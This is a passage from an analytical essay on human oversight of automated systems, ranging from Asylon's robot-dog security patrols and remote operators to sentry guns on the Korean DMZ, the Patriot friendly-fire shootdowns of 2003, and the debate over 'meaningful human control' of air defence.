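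Only three employees answered the researchers' survey, too few to represent the staff of one yard or Caltrans as a whole. One wanted more robot patrols at Caltrans yards, one did not, and one was neutral. Two agreed that Asylon had communicated successfully with the yard, and the third strongly disagreed.

In their comments, which are more useful than their votes, they mostly agreed that the robots were good at checking fixed cameras' blind spots. They also felt they had too little training to help a stranded robot or restart a charging station, the same weakness that Laird and colleagues had found at Anniston. Here, the project's set-up was partly to blame, because the researchers acted as Asylon's main contact and the company didn't get its usual chance to train the staff.

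### Who sits behind the robots now

Asylon told the researchers that by mid-2025 it had added automatic patrols along programmed routes, software that recognises people and vehicles, and two-way audio, so the current service may avoid some of the trial's problems. According to Asylon, routine patrols are now automated, and trained operators review every alert before anyone responds. If so, the operators are on the loop for patrolling and in the loop for the response.

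IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta* describes another company that keeps a person behind the robot. The security firm Undaunted uses robot dogs at apartment complexes, car parks and building sites. Its founder, Bryan Dinner, says that "there is a person on the other side of every robot" who speaks through it. In one video, a robot orders two people away from parked cars and they run off. A property manager says that crime has fallen since the robots arrived but, as at Shop 8, nobody has compared the site with a similar one that had no robots.

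The security-robot business is growing. Koetsier (2026) reports in *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* that Asylon and the security company Securitas have agreed to provide a US infrastructure organisation with 26 robotic systems for five years. The price works out at about $131,000 per system per year, close to the $142,000 per robot that Caltrans would have paid for a full year. The two prices aren't directly comparable because the new contract includes drones as well as robot dogs.

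Koetsier also says crime indices have dropped 13% for some of Asylon's logistics customers, but gives no source, period or comparison group. Equipment World repeats the company's count of more than 250,000 automated missions, which shows how much the robots are used but not how well they detect intruders.

Claims about savings are similarly hard to check. Assodigitale's *Cani robot con telecamere AI sostituiscono le guardie di sicurezza negli Usa*, an Italian summary of a Business Insider report, says that a robot can cost $80,000 to $130,000 a year less than guards for one post staffed around the clock. Such a post takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time guards, whose wages come to about $161,000 a year at the US median of $38,390. If a robot costs $131,000, the saving on wages is only $30,000, so the reported savings require substantial overheads for the guards or a cheaper robot. They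 also assume that the robot replaces the whole post, although somebody still has to meet an intruder in person.

In a case study published by Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot that Asylon adapts, a security manager at the agricultural company Bayer in Hawaii says each robot saves $90,000 a year. Remote operators there have reported nearby forest fires and damage by wild boar. As at Shop 8, the robots seem useful for finding problems other than theft.

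Enrique Lopezlira of the University of California, Berkeley, who studies low-wage work, does not expect robots to replace guards soon. According to Assodigitale, he thinks guards will keep the harder parts of the job and those with more responsibility. For a remote supervisor, this could mean steering fewer routine patrols and making more decisions about people like the man with the badge.

Asylon's chief executive says the company has about 50 robots at 25 customers, or two per customer on average. Operators at one remote centre can therefore cover many sites. This is efficient unless alarms cluster, for example when a storm affects several sites at once. A customer would need to know how many robots each operator watches at night and how long an operator takes to respond to an alert when several sites raise alarms at once.

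Software is also doing more of the monitoring. In March 2026, Asylon announced a partnership with Thrive Logic, whose AI agent monitors the robots' video, raises alerts when preset conditions occur and can notify the customer's staff automatically. Asylon says its operators continue to oversee the patrols. But if the operators rely on the agent's alerts instead of watching the video, they will not see the intruders the agent misses, as with the depot's "animal" filter.

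## Armed sentries and air-defence batteries

At Shop 8, the worst an inattentive operator could do was miss a thief. When the system guarding a place is armed, mistaking something harmless for a threat can kill somebody. Public accounts exist for two kinds of armed system, sentry guns and air-defence batteries. The main dispute about sentry guns is whether they can fire by themselves. Official inquiries have reconstructed how air-defence crews supervising automated weapons shot down friendly aircraft.

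### A sentry gun with two descriptions

South Korea's SGR-A1 is a fixed gun with cameras, built by Samsung Techwin to watch the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the fortified strip between the two Koreas. Velez-Green writes in *The South Korean Sentry* (2015) that it can spot a person up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. It can also give spoken warnings and recognise signs of surrender, such as raised hands.

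Sources disagree about whether the gun can fire without a human command if the person keeps coming. Velez-Green cites a university report for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news organisations as saying that it can select and engage targets by itself. A nearby operator could switch it off, and so would be on the loop. But Samsung Techwin's spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Human Rights Watch (2012) also says that the gun fires if a human grants the command, but calls it a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon.

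None of this evidence is strong. Velez-Green relies partly on a 2007 remark by the Samsung team's leader that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting. Velez-Green infers that the robot could make the decision too, but an engineer whose gun could not fire on its own might say the same thing. The news reports may not be independent. The denial is also weak evidence because, as Velez-Green points out, the company and the government could hardly admit to an automatic mode after the gun's bad press.

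As with the Altius drones, whether the gun needs a person's decision to fire depends on its software settings, so an outsider cannot tell by looking at it. A demonstration in which an operator fires shows only that the gun can wait for a person. An inspector would need to see what it does when it has recognised a target and nobody responds, and to know who may change that setting. TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* repeats Samsung's assurance that a person in a remote bunker must decide to fire, but adds that experts thought an operator could alter the robot to let it make that decision.

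The Super aEgis II, another South Korean gun, seems to have both modes. According to StrategyPage (2020), it can fire automatically at people trying to cross the DMZ, but more often operators in a control centre fire it remotely while watching several guns at once. Reports on Israel's Sentry Tech, a line of remotely controlled gun turrets on the Gaza border, say that an operator must give the order to fire.

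### One minute to decide

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends bases, troops and cities against missiles and aircraft. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. The Patriot has two modes that closely match the loop categories. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

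The Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where missing a warhead would have been far worse than firing at the wrong object. But the Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to manage each step. The Army then came to rely on it.

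In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

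The inquiry found that the crew had very little information with which to question the symbol:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircrew didn't know about it.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
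- Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given little attention to recognising false alarms.

The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, but the incident shows that even a short delay can improve a decision when new data is arriving. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

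It is unclear whether the crew was in or on the loop. Hawley attributes both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic operation, but the Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile. If the crew had to authorise the launch, they did so on the basis of a wrong label, and a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready again.

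On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for a target with its own radar and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

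While the launchers were on standby, the system would not fire if operators did nothing, but once they were ready, it would fire unless someone intervened. The order to make them ready sounded like mere preparation. Asking operators during training what the system would do next if nobody touched the controls, as suggested earlier for consoles, could have revealed this misunderstanding.

The official investigation seems to describe a deliberate launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation's finding that the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile". If the launch was deliberate, the main problem was the false missile track, not confusion about the mode. Hawley knew the system and talked to the investigators, but he had also been warning the Army about automatic operation since 1992, so his version supports a view he already held.

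Operators at two batteries and the command centre all believed that a missile was coming, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. One fault could therefore mislead both batteries, so the second report was poor confirmation of the first. A guard should be just as cautious about agreement between two robots that run the same software and both label a figure "animal".

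### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 war a substantial success overall. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each of those nine missiles. The batteries wrongly destroyed two aircraft, a very low rate of one per 20,500 sorties, but those two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements. With the same nine missiles engaged, keeping mistakes to 1% of engagements would have required an error rate of no more than about one in 450,000 sorties.

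Most of a guard's alarms are harmless because of the same arithmetic. A crew may come to trust a system because it is right about nearly every aircraft, even though almost one in five of its decisions to fire is wrong. The Defense Science Board found that operation was "largely automatic" and that operators were trained to trust the software. It considered this suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

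After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific approval for every launch, even in self-defence. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. He objects that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to request approval. No more ballistic missiles came during that phase of the war, so the rule was never tested against one.

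The Army also added checks on decisions to fire, included similar incidents in training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. However, Hawley writes that training did not become much longer and that crews still changed jobs before they were fully proficient. Similar mistakes continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

The British recommendations relied less on the vigilance of Patriot crews. They included checking every aircraft's identification signal after take-off and making sure a cockpit warning appears whenever the identification equipment fails. Either measure might have alerted the Tornado's crew to the fault before they came near the battery.

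### Whether human control became meaningless

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, use such accidents in a wider argument about air defence. They catalogue 28 systems and look closely at four that shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. Their argument has three premises:

1. As automation increased, operators went from making decisions to monitoring a machine.
2. Operators who monitor such a machine under time pressure, without understanding it well, sometimes have control in name only.
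3. Militaries have kept using these systems, so this reduced role has become accepted practice without open debate.

They conclude that a future treaty requiring "meaningful human control" could be undermined if governments already accept something much weaker.

The shift towards monitoring is well documented for the Patriot, but not every change has moved operators in that direction. The Air Force's 2003 rule required human approval again. Bode and Watts themselves describe how an infrared camera added to the French Crotale system gave operators better information about what they were looking at. A catalogue of automatic functions also cannot show how often crews use them.

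The premise about nominal control is harder to judge, because the accidents differ in how much the machine did.

| Aircraft shot down | Time available | Who or what decided to fire | Main mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | About 4 minutes | The captain of the US cruiser Vincennes | The crew thought a climbing airliner was descending to attack |
| British Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | The Patriot crew, according to the British inquiry | The crew accepted the label "anti-radiation missile" |
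| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | About 10 seconds | An Iranian operator, probably in manual mode | The operator took an airliner for a cruise missile |

All three crews were short of time, but the first and third cases were probably not failures of a veto. In the Iranian case, the operator reportedly tried to get authorisation, could not get through because of a communications problem, and fired anyway. Requiring approval gives little protection if the operator can act without it.

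Automation can still mislead a person who makes the final decision. The Aegis combat system on the Vincennes correctly showed the airliner climbing. However, Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. This may be why the crew thought the airliner was descending. A nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat plane.

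Bode and Watts chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can show that human control sometimes fails, but not how often. When an operator stops a mistaken launch, there is no wreckage and there may be no public inquiry. The claim that control is meaningless in *some* situations is well supported, but the title implies a broader one.

The evidence that nominal human control has become accepted practice is mixed. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile-defence system fires, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley complains that in practice the requirement can mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. But the US Navy redesigned parts of the Aegis display after the Vincennes disaster, and the Air Force's rule severely restricted the Patriot. These responses suggest that militaries don't simply accept nominal control.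 They have, however, continued to rely on supervision without showing that it works, which is enough to justify Bode and Watts's concern about a treaty.

Bode and Watts say that for control to be meaningful, operators must understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation and be able to question the machine's choice. They should also be able to stop an attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on the first three requirements because their training had not prepared them for false alarms, they lacked the wider air picture and they had only a minute to investigate.

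### Speed, human error and training

One reply to Bode and Watts is that a salvo leaves no time to approve each shot. Hawley accepts this, despite criticising how the Army used the Patriot, and warns that operators who supervise too closely in such an attack could be overwhelmed. This is a convincing reason to have an automatic mode available against missiles, but it does not justify leaving that mode on when many friendly aircraft are flying.

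It is much less convincing for a person on foot. Somebody detected by the SGR-A1 two miles away would need 36 minutes to reach it, walking straight towards it at 1.5 metres per second. At night, with detection at one mile, the walk would take 18 minutes. Hills and trees could shorten these times greatly, and an attack by vehicles or snipers would leave far less time. Still, an operator with even five minutes would have much more time than the Patriot crew or the supervisor in the earlier veto example.

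Another reply is that people also make mistakes without automation. Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. A comparison with human performance is reasonable, but it requires error rates on the same targets. It would also have to include people working with the machine, because a crew that has learned to trust a display may repeat its errors. The earlier experiments on over-trust suggest that this can easily happen.

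The British inquiry gives some reason to think better training and displays could help, since the Patriot crew's training and lack of information both contributed to the accident. *Machine Failing*, however, argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the Patriot's classification. It puts more blame on a development process that consulted users too late for their advice to change the design. One early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that, according to Hawley, an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the panel anyway.

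Training also has limits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that interfaces contribute to over-reliance even among highly trained users such as pilots. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It therefore wants systems certified before the government awards a contract, so that officials can see where a system is likely to fail. Some conditions can still change in service. The Air Force changed who could authorise a Patriot launch within days, but a rule change could not give crews more time or better radar data.

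In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 and almost hit another, as The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports. The incident shows that the identification problems of 1988 and 2003 are not confined to old equipment or inexperienced forces. It does not by itself show that automation was to blame, because a crew can misidentify an aircraft in any mode.

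### Whether an automatic sentry could prevent a war

Velez-Green argues that automatic sentry guns would make North Korea less likely to attack, since leaders often start wars because they expect to win. Human sentries get tired, distracted or frightened. A gun that waits for approval avoids some of these problems, but waves of attackers or intrusions at several points could overwhelm its operators. A gun that can fire without approval would keep defending the border even then.

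Each step is plausible, but Velez-Green offers no evidence of how much deterrence the last one adds. South Korea already has thousands of soldiers along the DMZ, and guns that need human approval to fire would strengthen their defence too. A North Korean leader willing to face both may not be deterred by guns that fire slightly sooner.

Deterrence also conflicts with secrecy. A capability can deter an enemy only if the enemy believes it exists, but the maker denies that the SGR-A1 can fire by itself, and Velez-Green thinks South Korea could not admit to such a capability. Rumours might still make North Korea cautious. Announcing the capability would deter more reliably, but it would bring back the criticism that the denials were meant to avoid.

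Velez-Green accepts that the gun cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but says there are no civilians in the DMZ. Samsung's engineers therefore programmed it to treat anyone there as an enemy. He says such a weapon would be unsuitable for the US–Mexican border, where most people who cross illegally are not military threats. But a person in the DMZ may be a defector or a lost South Korean soldier. Recognising raised hands would help only if the person knew to raise them and the software interpreted the gesture correctly.

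The operator's veto does little to protect the first person the gun mistakes for an enemy. Velez-Green concedes that the operator probably couldn't foresee the error, and could only switch the gun off afterwards to prevent more deaths. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that operators be able to intervene before damage becomes unacceptable, and switching the gun off afterwards meets that standard only if one wrongful death is acceptable.

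Campaigners also fear that such weapons would make war more likely, because governments would risk fewer of their own soldiers. Velez-Green replies that this applies less to defensive guns if they are fixed in place and have too short a range to support an invasion. This distinction is reasonable, and inspectors could check both features more easily than the software.

A defensive gun could still escalate an accident. In 2020, North Korean soldiers fired four heavy machine-gun bullets into a South Korean guard post, and the South Koreans fired about 30 rounds back. Nobody was hurt, and the shooting stopped. According to StrategyPage, North Korea later said that inexperienced troops had fired by accident. A South Korean Super aEgis II was also faulty during the incident, so machines meant to be more dependable than tired soldiers can fail at a critical moment too. The human soldiers also returned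 fire at what was apparently an accident, but they could decide when to stop. An automatic gun would need rules set in advance for when to stop, or an operator who could stop it before the other side fired again.
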